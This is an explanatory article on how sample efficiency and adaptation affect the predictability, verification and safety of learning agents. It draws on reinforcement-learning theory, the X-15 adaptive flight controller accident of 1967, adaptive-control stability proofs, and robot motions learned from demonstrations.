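# How sample efficiency and adaptation affect the predictability and safety of learning agents

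## What learning from few interactions, adaptation and predictability mean

A learning agent is a system, such as a robot arm or a game-playing program, that observes its surroundings, acts, and changes its behaviour based on the results. Some agents master a task after a handful of attempts, while others need millions. An agent is *sample-efficient* if it reaches a given level of performance with little experience. *Adaptation* means changing behaviour in response to a situation that is new to the agent, whether in the laboratory or long after deployment.

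Engineers want robots that learn quickly and adapt. A robot that learns in an hour costs less than one that needs a year, and a robot that adapts can keep working with a worn motor or an unfamiliar load. But these properties can make robots harder to approve. The people who approve them want to know in advance what a robot will do, and they mostly find out by watching it for a long time while it stays the same. A robot that learns quickly may give them little behavior to watch, and one that adapts keeps changing. How much this matters depends on the case and on how we define learning quickly, adapting and being safe.

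### An agent and its task

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn from trial and reward. Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot has two *states*, high battery and low battery. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, to go home and recharge. It gets a *reward* of 1 for each can it collects. If the battery runs out during a search, the robot gets a reward of −3, has to be rescued, and starts again with a full charge. The *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. This robot's policy fits on one line, but in many modern robots the policy is a neural network that turns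 camera images into motor commands.

The last part of an MDP is the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given these, earlier states and actions don't matter. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state description include everything about the past that affects the future. If old batteries drain faster, for example, the state should include the battery's age. An agent that cannot observe the age will find that the same action has different results from one month to the next, and adaptation is one way of coping with that.

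Sutton and Barto don't specify the numbers, so suppose that a search collects four cans on average, that a search begun on a high battery leaves it low one time in five, and that a search begun on a low battery drains it completely one time in ten. We can then calculate the long-run results of three policies.

| When the battery is low, the robot | Reward per step | Rescues per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
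| always searches | 3.53 | 6.7 |
| searches 41% of the time, otherwise recharges | 3.36 | 1.0 |
| always recharges | 3.33 | 0 |

The policy with the highest reward leaves the robot stranded every fifteen steps. The learning works correctly, but the designer set the penalty for a rescue at 3, and with these numbers it would have to exceed 6 for recharging to earn more reward.

Designers who do not want to guess such a penalty can use a *constrained* MDP, which keeps the thing to avoid apart from the reward. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to a second condition, that the expected sum of a separate cost stays within a budget B:

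maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B

Here s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If each rescue has a cost of 1 and the budget is one rescue per hundred steps, the best policy is the middle row of the table.

That row also shows a weakness of the method. The robot's battery still runs flat, only less often, because the budget caps an average. That may be good enough for empty batteries, but *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, in general, a policy can satisfy the budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. It proposes checking each action separately against a threshold computed from the remaining budget and time. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement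 Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) likewise describes the constrained MDP as giving only statistical guarantees for a plant with a maximum temperature, since a single overheating does not break the constraint.

### Sample efficiency and the counting of mistakes

The precise measure of sample efficiency is *sample complexity*, which Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the number of samples an agent must draw from its environment to satisfy a stated performance criterion. An agent that needs fewer samples is more sample-efficient. The number is meaningful only alongside the criterion and the kind of access the agent has to its environment. A simulator that can start from any state on request makes learning much easier than a real environment in which the agent experiences one continuous sequence of events and can't return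 to the start. A claim such as "learned in twenty trials" is therefore incomplete unless it also states the criterion, the kind of access, and any knowledge the agent already had from elsewhere.

For the unbroken chain, Kakade proposed a measure that he called the *sample complexity of exploration*. Take each step t, and compare the value V of what the agent is about to do with the value V* of the best possible behaviour from the same state. The measure is the number of steps on which

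V(sₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε

where ε is a tolerance. In words, it is the number of steps on which the agent is clearly worse than optimal. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, adopt this definition and draw the natural consequence from it, that a fast learner is one that acts poorly as few times as possible. If mistakes are what makes a learning machine dangerous, a more sample-efficient machine is to that extent a safer one.

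For some algorithms, this number has a proven upper bound. R-MAX, for example, treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward, which makes it try that action. Strehl and colleagues show that, with S states and A actions, it takes at most on the order of S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) poor steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kakade's version of the result holds however long the agent runs, so the mistakes do not accumulate forever. But the bounds are very high. With two states, three actions, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the expression gives twelve billion steps for a task no bigger than the can-collecting robot's. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative in practice. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) later matched the upper and lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, but these still describe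 the worst case. Fast learning means few mistakes under this definition, but the proofs give little indication of how many mistakes a real robot will make.

### When a mistake is final

All this assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Strehl and colleagues state that their definition does not limit when the agent acts poorly or how poorly it acts. The comparison with V* is also a problem, because V* is the best that is possible *from the agent's current state*. Suppose a robot drives down a stairwell on its first step and breaks. That step counts as one mistake. From then on no action is better than any other, so every action counts as optimal. The count stays at one, so the robot counts as an excellent learner by this measure.

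Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the same defect with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. An agent that lands in Hell still counts as successful under any measure that judges it only from its current state onward. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with formal guarantees assume mistakes are recoverable and essentially rely on trying everything. That assumption is false for most physical systems, which would break before they had explored much, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) noted in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) attributes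 the difficulty to exploration itself, because an agent that explores must choose inputs whose consequences it cannot foresee.

Averages mislead here too. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a delivery robot with two routes. The short route earns 90 points a trip but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The long route earns 80 points and is safe. The short route has the higher average per trip, at about 89 points, but the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred short trips. These figures imply that the safe route has the higher expected total by the 23rd trip. The per-trip average is misleading because it assumes a working robot is available for every trip. Baumann and colleagues also describe a gamble in which even the long-run expectation misleads. A player stakes everything on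 each coin toss and either gains 50% or loses 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, while the typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5%. A fleet owner might reasonably rely on the average over many machines, but that average is a poor guide for someone standing next to one of them.

An agent that cannot find out by trial which actions are fatal must get that knowledge from another source. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give it a mentor it can ask what to do. They show that in general an agent must either keep asking constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, but that the rate of asking can fall towards zero when the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to tasks in which the agent must also earn reward, on the assumption that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Their bound on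 the total shortfall against the mentor grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of dimensions of the state. For a state described by ten numbers, the bound on the average shortfall per step halves only when the run becomes about four million times longer. The proof therefore shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it does not provide a quick way to achieve it.

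### Why few data require a strong prior

Outside knowledge also makes fast learning possible. It is usually called a *prior*, meaning whatever a learner assumes or already knows before it sees data from the new task. A classic result from the theory of learning by example, which Leslie Valiant began in 1984, gives an idea of the quantities involved.

Let a learner choose among a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and let it pick any rule that agrees with all the examples so far. The danger is that a bad rule agrees with them by luck. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases survives m independent examples with probability at most (1−ε)ᵐ, which is below e^(−εm). With |H| candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

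m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, meaning at most 1% errors with 95% confidence, a learner with a million candidate rules needs about 1,681 examples, and one with a hundred needs about 760. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, fifty examples are enough to choose among seven rules with the same confidence. A robot that learns a skill from fifty examples has not searched through millions of possibilities with that assurance; a person or earlier training had already ruled out nearly all of them.

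The bound is a sufficient condition, so a lucky or well-designed learner may need fewer examples. A graded form of the bound is closer to how large neural networks behave. It gives each rule h a weight P(h) before the learner sees any data, instead of listing some rules and excluding the rest. The weights add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. With the same ε and δ, about 369 examples are enough for a rule that starts with weight one half, and 1,681 for a rule that starts with weight one in a million. The same learner is therefore quick on tasks its prior favours and slow on others. If the correct rule has no weight at all, the learner can't learn it from any amount of data.

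Reinforcement learning has the same pattern. Strehl and colleagues let an algorithm start from rough estimates of how good each action is, and the bound on the number of poor steps shrinks as these estimates get closer to the true values. They also report that knowledge of a task's structure can reduce sample complexity exponentially. But the estimates must never be too low, because an agent that starts by underestimating a good action may never try it, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Much of what a fast learner will do is already in its prior, so predicting its behavior requires studying that prior, which nobody has written down for a large pretrained network.

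### Where an agent stores what it has learned

Sample efficiency describes how much experience an agent needs to learn, and adaptation describes whether its behaviour still changes after it has learned. An agent can have one without the other. It may learn a task in minutes and never change again, or it may need years of simulated practice to become a controller that adjusts to a new load within a second.

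Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort adaptive systems by the place in which the change is stored. Their starting point is a frozen system, in which each query is independent of the ones before. They then distinguish three levels:

- CL1, in-context: the system accumulates information during one session, and this affects its responses, but the information is gone when the session ends. A walking robot whose network infers from the last few steps that the floor is slippery would be a counterpart in machinery.
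- CL2, storage-based: the system writes to an external store, such as a file or a database, and reads from it in later sessions. The can-collecting robot could keep a map of the rooms where it has found cans.
- CL3, parameter-based: experience changes the system's own parameters, above all the weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. A robot that retrains overnight on the day's recordings does this.

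A single system can combine several levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues defined these levels for general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots, and they note that other designs may need different ones. Engineers also use "frozen" more loosely, for any policy whose weights no longer change, even if it still adapts in context. A certificate that the weights are fixed therefore doesn't show how much the behaviour can vary. How to undo a change also depends on where it is stored. One can clear a context by restarting and read or delete a file, but a weight update is spread over a great many numbers, so the practical way to undo it is to restore an earlier copy.

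Some agents adapt for a while and then stop. In the standard theory, there is a fixed thing to learn, and the performance lost by not knowing it shrinks to zero. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with agents that should never stop adapting, such as a program that forecasts electricity prices in a market that keeps shifting. They argue that limited memory and computing power can make endless adaptation worthwhile even in a world that does not change, because an agent that cannot retain everything does better if it keeps replacing what it has stored with what it currently needs. Evaluators therefore cannot always wait for an adaptive agent to settle before examining it.

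### Predictability, verification and safety

An agent is *predictable* to the extent that an observer can say in advance what it will do in a given situation. It is *verified* if someone has shown, by proof or by testing, that it meets a stated requirement. It is *safe* if it does not violate its safety constraint, a condition separate from its reward, in the situations it encounters. An agent can have any one of these properties without the other two, though people often use the words interchangeably.

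Predictability, verification and safety are separate properties. A cart rolling straight towards an open stairwell at a constant speed is predictable, but it is unverified and unsafe. A robot wandering the same corridor might have a speed limiter that its makers have proved correct. That verifies that the robot will never exceed one metre per second, but observers still can't predict where it will go, and the proof doesn't cover the stairs. A newly trained robot might be unpredictable and untested but still safe, because its policy happens never to take it near an edge, though nobody would have the evidence to call it safe.

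Predictability also depends on how detailed the forecast is. An observer may be unable to predict the can-collecting robot's path and still be quite sure that it will be back at its charger by evening. Adaptation often makes the path harder to predict but the return easier to predict, because a robot that corrects for a worn wheel gets back in more circumstances than one that does not. It is less clear how adaptation affects predictability over longer periods. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that systems that keep learning might behave like the weather, with tiny differences in early experience growing into large differences in what they do. They offer this as a plausible analogy, and only experiments on particular systems could settle how far it applies.

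### How many trials a test takes

A proof of good behaviour is a *guarantee*, valid only under its listed assumptions. Without a proof, verification means testing, and the number of trials needed can be calculated. If an agent fails on a fraction p of occasions, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. When no trial fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, which is about 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, we can therefore say that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 trials if none fail, and more than 4,700 if one does.

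At five minutes a trial, 2,995 trials take over ten days of uninterrupted running. A robot that learns its task in fifty trials needs a little over four hours.

The 3/n rule is the earlier bound with a single candidate rule, where |H| = 1 and ln|H| = 0. At the same error rate and confidence, a learner with many candidates therefore needs more examples than a tester with one. Checking can still take longer than learning because the learner and the tester rarely work to the same standard. Most people would say that a robot arm that succeeds 95 times in 100 has learned its task, but the requirement for working near people may be one failure in many thousands. The robot also benefits from its prior without having to justify it. If the prior is right, ten trials may be enough for the robot to behave correctly, but a tester who cannot assume the prior is right has to gather the evidence by counting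 outcomes.

Counting clean trials gives a bound only if the trials are independent and resemble the situations of actual use. Clean trials on dry floors give no bound for wet ones, a mismatch researchers call *distribution shift*. The agent must also stay the same throughout, so a weight update after trial 2,000 puts the earlier trials in doubt. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider retesting after every change infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. A tester can avoid some of the counting by using the same kind of knowledge that helped the robot learn quickly. For instance, the tester can use a model of the robot's mechanics to prove that certain movements never occur, though the proof holds only as long as the model is accurate.

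## The X-15 aircraft and its self-adjusting controller, 1967

Engineers faced these problems in flight long before robots learned from data. In the 1960s, NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 rocket aircraft to the edge of space. One of them had a controller that changed its own settings in the air. The controller worked well for almost six years, but on 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Analysts still disagree about how much the adaptation was to blame.

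### Why the gain had to change

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. Its rocket took it as high as 354,200 feet, and it glided down to land about twelve minutes after release. The pressure of the oncoming air varied during flight from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). A small movement of the tail therefore turned the aircraft sharply in dense air but had almost no effect near the top of the climb.

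A controller's *gain* is how strongly it answers an error. Suppose the aircraft rolls at a rate p that the pilot did not ask for. The controller turns the tail surfaces by an angle δ = −Kp, where K is the gain, and each degree of tail angle produces an angular acceleration L. The roll rate then follows

dp/dt = −LKp

and dies away faster the larger LK is. If thinner air cuts L to a tenth, K must become ten times larger for the aircraft to respond as before.

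A permanently high gain would not work, because real tail surfaces respond after a delay, τ. In this simple model, the roll dies away only while LKτ is less than π/2. Above the *critical gain*, K = π/(2Lτ), each correction arrives so late that it strengthens the oscillation it should damp. A controller that always stays just below the critical gain keeps LK, and therefore the aircraft's response, almost constant without measuring L.

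The usual alternative is to measure speed and altitude and look up a gain in a table. This requires accurate aerodynamic data and working sensors for the whole flight, but the X-15's pilots used their conventional pressure-based instruments only below 80,000 feet and Mach 2.

### How the MH-96 found its gain

The Honeywell company's MH-96 controller put the trick into practice. NASA and Thompson and Welsh (1970), in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how it worked:

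1. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A circuit turned the stick movement into the smooth response that the designers wanted, with a time constant of half a second in pitch (nose up or down) and a third of a second in roll.
2. A gyroscope measured the actual rate. The controller multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.
3. A filter extracted from the control signal the one frequency at which the control loop starts to oscillate when its gain is too high. Another circuit compared the size of that oscillation with a fixed reference.
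4. If the oscillation was smaller than the reference, motors raised the gain. If it was larger, they lowered it.

The gain therefore rose until the tail surfaces began to oscillate slightly, and then it stayed near that level. Engineers call a self-sustaining oscillation of steady size a *limit cycle*, and the MH-96 lowered the gain when it detected a tiny one.

The controller adapted in a very simple way. It adjusted one number, the gain, for each axis of rotation and kept no memory of earlier flights. It adapted quickly because its designers had built in a strong prior, the assumption that an oscillation at the chosen frequency appears only when the gain is too high. They did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics.

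### Results over 65 flights

The MH-96 first flew in December 1961. After seven acceptance flights, nine pilots used it on 58 more. The other two X-15s had conventional fixed-gain controllers, so the two types can be compared.

Pilots rated the two kinds about equally in most phases of flight. The MH-96 was clearly better above the atmosphere and during re-entry, where its high gain damped oscillations before the air thickened. A pilot could not easily do this by hand, because the frequency of the oscillations kept changing. In a simulator, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling to versions of the X-15 so unstable that no pilot could fly them unaided. The system was also reliable. In 65 flights, NASA counted two lasting failures that affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Technicians on the ground found eight other failed components.

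This kind of compensation makes an aircraft's response more predictable but its condition harder for the pilot to judge. Pilots who lowered the landing gear no longer felt the change in balance that normally confirmed it had moved. As the aircraft slowed, neither the force on the stick nor the response to it changed, so the aircraft felt solid until it went out of control. Thompson and Welsh attribute most of these effects to the fact that the stick commanded a rate of rotation, a feature that a fixed-gain controller can also provide. But they add that pilots remained uneasy about how much authority the system had.

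The gain often missed its target. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contained some of the frequency that the filter let through, so they lowered the gain when nothing was wrong with it. This rarely mattered, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at the lowest gain.

Errors that set the gain too high were more dangerous. A large, slow signal could drive the electronics to their limits and hide the small oscillation, and the gain then rose past its critical value. The hydraulic actuators made this worse because they could move the tail surfaces at no more than 26° per second. Swinging a surface smoothly through ±10° once a second takes a peak speed of 63° per second. When an actuator can't move fast enough, a condition called *rate saturation*, it falls behind its commands, and the added delay lowers the critical gain. The X-15 also used the same two tail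 surfaces for pitch and roll, so a pitch command that took all the available movement left none for roll. On two flights this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

### Flight 3-65

Most of the times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr, and the last two altitudes come from Thompson and Welsh.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15. |
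| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports malfunction lights for the flight computer and instruments. |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes too far. The nose starts drifting to the right. |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disconnected. |
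| 10:32:51 | Ground control tells him that he has passed the top of the climb, at about 261,000 feet. |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin near 120,000 feet and enters a steep inverted dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces begin swinging to and fro at 26° per second. |
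| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up, near 60,000 feet. |

The controller's gain was at times too low and at times too high on this flight. During the climb, the electrical noise lowered it. In dense air that would have done little harm, but the MH-96 also used its gain to detect when the air was thin enough to need the steering rockets. It armed them when the average gain reached 90% of its maximum and disarmed them when it fell to 60%. With the gain too low, the rockets stayed off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and no light indicated this to Adams. By chance, they had just come back on each time he started a planned manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded normally.

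When Adams took over by hand, he apparently misread his display and turned the nose further the wrong way. The spin began at 240,000 feet, with the nose 90° off the flight path. During the spin, his large commands and the fast rotation hid the small oscillation, and the gains rose to their maximum when they should have fallen as the aircraft dropped into denser air. The pitch loop became unstable, and the tail surfaces swept back and forth through 20° at their top speed, completing a cycle about every one and a half seconds. Adams had lost effective control of both pitch and roll.

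### Who or what caused the loss

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) described this as the only fatal aerospace accident up to then involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Popular accounts often blame the adaptive system. For example, The Aviationist's *That time an X-15 rocket plane entered hypersonic spin at Mach 5* (2017) reports that the system caused the oscillation that led to the break-up.

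Engineers have attributed the accident to a wider range of causes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) focuses mainly on the electrical, flight-control and instrument failures and how they affected the pilot's decisions. Their companion analysis, the source of the timeline, focuses mainly on the people involved. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), at MIT and Boeing, simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, reproduced a crash, and then repeated the simulated flight with a modern adaptive controller.

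| Analysis | Adaptation | Actuators | Displays | The pilot's situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Welsh | Shares the blame, because it should have coped with such conditions | Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation | No warning that the steering rockets were off | Distracted; did not lower the gain by hand |
| Barshi and colleagues | A known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain; the oscillation broke the aircraft | Surfaces moved at their maximum rate, which is not a separate item in the list of causes | One instrument with two modes; no backup when the computer failed | Extreme workload, no warning from the ground; forgot to disengage the MH-96 |
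| Dydek and colleagues | The gain choices were inadequate, and no proof of stability existed | One tail surface lost 80% of its effect | Not modelled | An automatic routine took the pilot's place |

Barshi and colleagues agree with the popular account that oscillation in the last seconds produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that switching the MH-96 off would probably have prevented it. But by then the aircraft had spun for half a minute, for reasons that had little to do with how fast the tail moved. The experiment that caused the arcing had never undergone environmental testing, and ground control kept telling Adams that he was in good shape after his instruments had become unreliable. Barshi and colleagues think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of trouble.

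The official investigators had also suspected vertigo, and Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that they recommended medical screening for it. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

*Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports limit cycles at high air pressure on X-15 flights with the earlier stability augmentation system, so they were not peculiar to the adaptive system either. Adaptation added a way for the gain to reach a dangerous value unnoticed. Thompson and Welsh also doubt that the aircraft needed an adaptive controller, because the fixed-gain X-15s flew satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. Even so, NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* notes that an adaptive system planned for its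 Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's.

The MIT reconstruction is the weakest of these as an account of the accident. Dydek and colleagues worked from a radio transcript because they believed no flight data were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the gain and tail movements in 1970. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, whereas the traces show the gain falling and the rockets switching off. Their simulated aircraft also never came out of its spin, although the real one did.

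The modern controller completed the flight with the damaged tail surface. This is good evidence that it can tolerate this fault in simulation, but it does not support the paper's broader claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

### What stability proofs added

No one had proved that the MH-96 would remain stable. From the 1970s on, control theorists developed adaptive controllers with proofs of stability. A common type compares the aircraft's response with a *reference model*, a calculation of how the aircraft should respond, and adjusts its own gains according to the difference.

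A small example shows how such a proof works. Let the machine's output y follow dy/dt = −y + 2u, where u is the control signal. The designer does not know the numbers 1 and 2, only that a positive u pushes y up. The output should follow a reference model dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r, where r is the command. The controller uses two adjustable gains:

u = kᵣr − kᵧy

With kᵣ = 1.5 and kᵧ = 1 the match is exact. As the controller cannot know this, it adjusts the gains using the error e = y − yₘ:

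dkᵣ/dt = −γre and dkᵧ/dt = γye

Here γ sets the speed of adaptation. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a kind of energy, equal to e²/2 plus the squared errors of the two gains, each divided by γ. This sum falls at the rate 3e², so it never grows. For any bounded command, the tracking error therefore shrinks to zero, whatever gains the controller started with.

The proof does not show that the gains reach their correct values, because the machine can follow a constant command equally well with many pairs of gains. The proof also requires the machine to have exactly the assumed form, with no disturbance and no limits on u.

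Dydek and colleagues relaxed the last of these conditions. Their controller calculates how much of the error comes from a tail surface that has reached the end of its travel and adapts only to the rest, so the gains do not keep changing in response to an error that no gain could remove. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky analyzed the stability of controllers of this type that switch between several flight conditions.

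But the limit in that design is on how far a surface can move (±30° in the simulation), while the X-15's surfaces had reached the limit on how fast they could move. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) covers both limits, but its filter adds lag, which requires a more elaborate controller. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, describe the combined effects of rate and acceleration limits as largely unexplored.

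### Rohrs's counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, challenged the assumption that the model matches the machine's form exactly. They argued that real machines always have some fast dynamics that the model omits, and are always subject to small disturbances. Their best-known example takes the machine above and adds a lag between the control signal and its effect. The lag, written 229/(s² + 30s + 229) in control engineering notation, is about fifteen times faster than the machine's own response, so most engineers would leave it out of the model.

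With fixed gains, leaving it out would do no harm, because the loop stays stable for positive kᵧ up to about 17 and the intended value is 1. But with an adaptive controller, kᵧ may not stay near 1. It can move away in two ways.

One cause of instability is a command that contains a fast oscillation, at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second. At that frequency, the lag makes the output move in exactly the opposite direction to the control signal. The adjustment rule was derived for a machine that never lags that far. The rule responds to the resulting error by raising both gains, which makes the error larger, and the gains keep rising until the system becomes unstable.

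The other needs only a constant command and a small oscillating disturbance in the measured output. The disturbance appears in both y and e, so their product contains its square, which has a positive average. As a result, kᵧ slowly rises, and kᵣ rises with it, keeping the average output correct. Someone watching the output would see good tracking with a little noise for a long time, then a sudden loss of stability as kᵧ passed 17.

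The first-order machine in the proof has no critical gain, so the controller doesn't check for one. The MH-96 had faults, but it did include a circuit that checked for critical gain.

### Replies to Rohrs

Åström (1983), in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control*, answered an earlier version of the argument. He traced the drift to commands that carry too little information, since a constant command is not enough to determine two gains. The gains stay near their proper values when commands vary enough at frequencies where the model is accurate. This explains the failure well, but varying the commands enough to prevent it may require shaking the aircraft, which few pilots or passengers would want.

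Ioannou and Kokotović (1984), in *Instability Analysis and Improvement of Robustness of Adaptive Control*, added a *leakage* term to the adjustment rule. It constantly pulls each gain back towards zero, or towards a value chosen in advance, so that a small steady push can no longer move the gain without limit. But leakage also pulls on gains that are already correct, so the tracking error may no longer vanish even without a disturbance.

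A third remedy acts only when the gains become large. Dydek and colleagues use Kreisselmeier and Narendra's (1982) version, which adds a restoring term once the combined size of the gains exceeds a preset bound. In *Robust Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues applied a related method to Rohrs's example and proved that all signals stay bounded for a class of neglected dynamics.

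This answers the claim that adaptive controllers of this type inevitably fail, but to choose the bound safely, a designer needs some idea of the lag that the model left out. In the example, the bound must keep kᵧ below 17. The conclusion is also weaker than the original proof's, because a bounded error can still be too large for a particular aircraft.

The speed of adaptation remains a difficulty. In *L1 Adaptive Control*, Hovakimyan warns that fast adaptation in earlier designs produces high-frequency oscillations in the control signal and reduces the delay the loop can tolerate. She promotes a rival method meant to separate the speed of adaptation from robustness, so she has an interest in the comparison. But she also reports that at Boeing, finding the best rate of adaptation for the earlier designs depended heavily on large numbers of expensive randomised simulations.

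## Robot motions learned from a few demonstrations with a proof of convergence

The adaptive controllers that followed the X-15 were hard to prove stable because their gains could drift to values that no longer suited the machine. Some robot engineers avoid this problem by restricting in advance what a robot can learn. A person demonstrates a movement a few times, and a program picks the closest match from a set of motions that all end at the goal, so the demonstrations affect only how the robot gets there.

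### A motion as a rule for velocity

A robot's movement can be stored as a *dynamical system*, which assigns a velocity to every position, like a map of the currents in a lake. If someone pushes the robot, it looks up the velocity at its new position and carries on. A movement stored as a list of positions and times is of little use once a push has moved the robot off the listed path.

The simplest such rule is linear:

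v = A(x − x*)

Here x is the position of the robot's hand, x* is the goal and A is a matrix. The velocity is zero at the goal, but that doesn't show that the hand will get there. A *Lyapunov function*, like the one in the proof for adaptive controllers, can show it. For a motion, this is a quantity V that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path. An obvious candidate is the squared distance to the goal. It changes at the rate

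dV/dt = (x − x*)ᵀ(A + Aᵀ)(x − x*)

The largest and smallest values of this expression at distance 1 from the goal are eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the distance always shrinks. In two dimensions, two matrices that look alike give different results:

| A | A + Aᵀ | Eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[−1, 1], [0, −1]] | [[−2, 1], [1, −2]] | −1 and −3 | passes |
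| [[−1, 3], [0, −1]] | [[−2, 3], [3, −2]] | 1 and −5 | fails |

Yet the second motion also reaches the goal from every starting point. A hand that starts one unit right of the goal and one unit above it is 1.41 units away. The distance grows to 1.63 after about half a second, then shrinks to 0.11 after five seconds. The test is *conservative*, meaning that it rejects some motions that do reach the goal. This matters because a robot that reaches around the side of a shelf has to move away from its goal first.

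The second motion passes the test with a different Lyapunov function, V = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), where P is a matrix that weights squared vertical distance four times as heavily as squared horizontal distance. The test now uses the eigenvalues of AᵀP + PA, which are about −0.8 and −9.2, both negative. *Generation of Conservative Dynamical Systems Based on Stiffness Encoding* (2024) describes the same step in earlier research. SEDS, a 2011 method, could accurately reproduce only movements that always approach the goal. LPV-DS, from 2018, added the weights and could follow more varied curves.

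### Fitting the rule to demonstrations

A single matrix describes only simple curves, so LPV-DS blends several. *Directionality-Aware Mixture Model Parallel Sampling for Efficient Linear Parameter Varying Dynamical System Learning* (2023) describes the fitting in two steps:

1. The program groups the demonstrated points into overlapping bell-shaped (Gaussian) regions. For any position x, the weight γₖ(x) is the probability that x belongs to region k, and the weights add up to 1.
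2. It chooses a matrix Aₖ for each region so that the blended velocity, v = Σ γₖ(x)Aₖ(x − x*), comes as close as possible to the demonstrated velocities. Every Aₖ must pass the Lyapunov test.

All the regions must pass the test with the same P, because blending motions that each reach the goal can produce one that doesn't. The failed matrix from the table and its mirror image, [[−1, 0], [3, −1]], each lead to the goal on their own, but an equal blend of the two, [[−1, 1.5], [1.5, −1]], moves a hand at (1, 1) away from the goal at a velocity of (0.5, 0.5). With a shared P, dV/dt is a weighted average of negative numbers, so V falls everywhere, including in places that nobody demonstrated.

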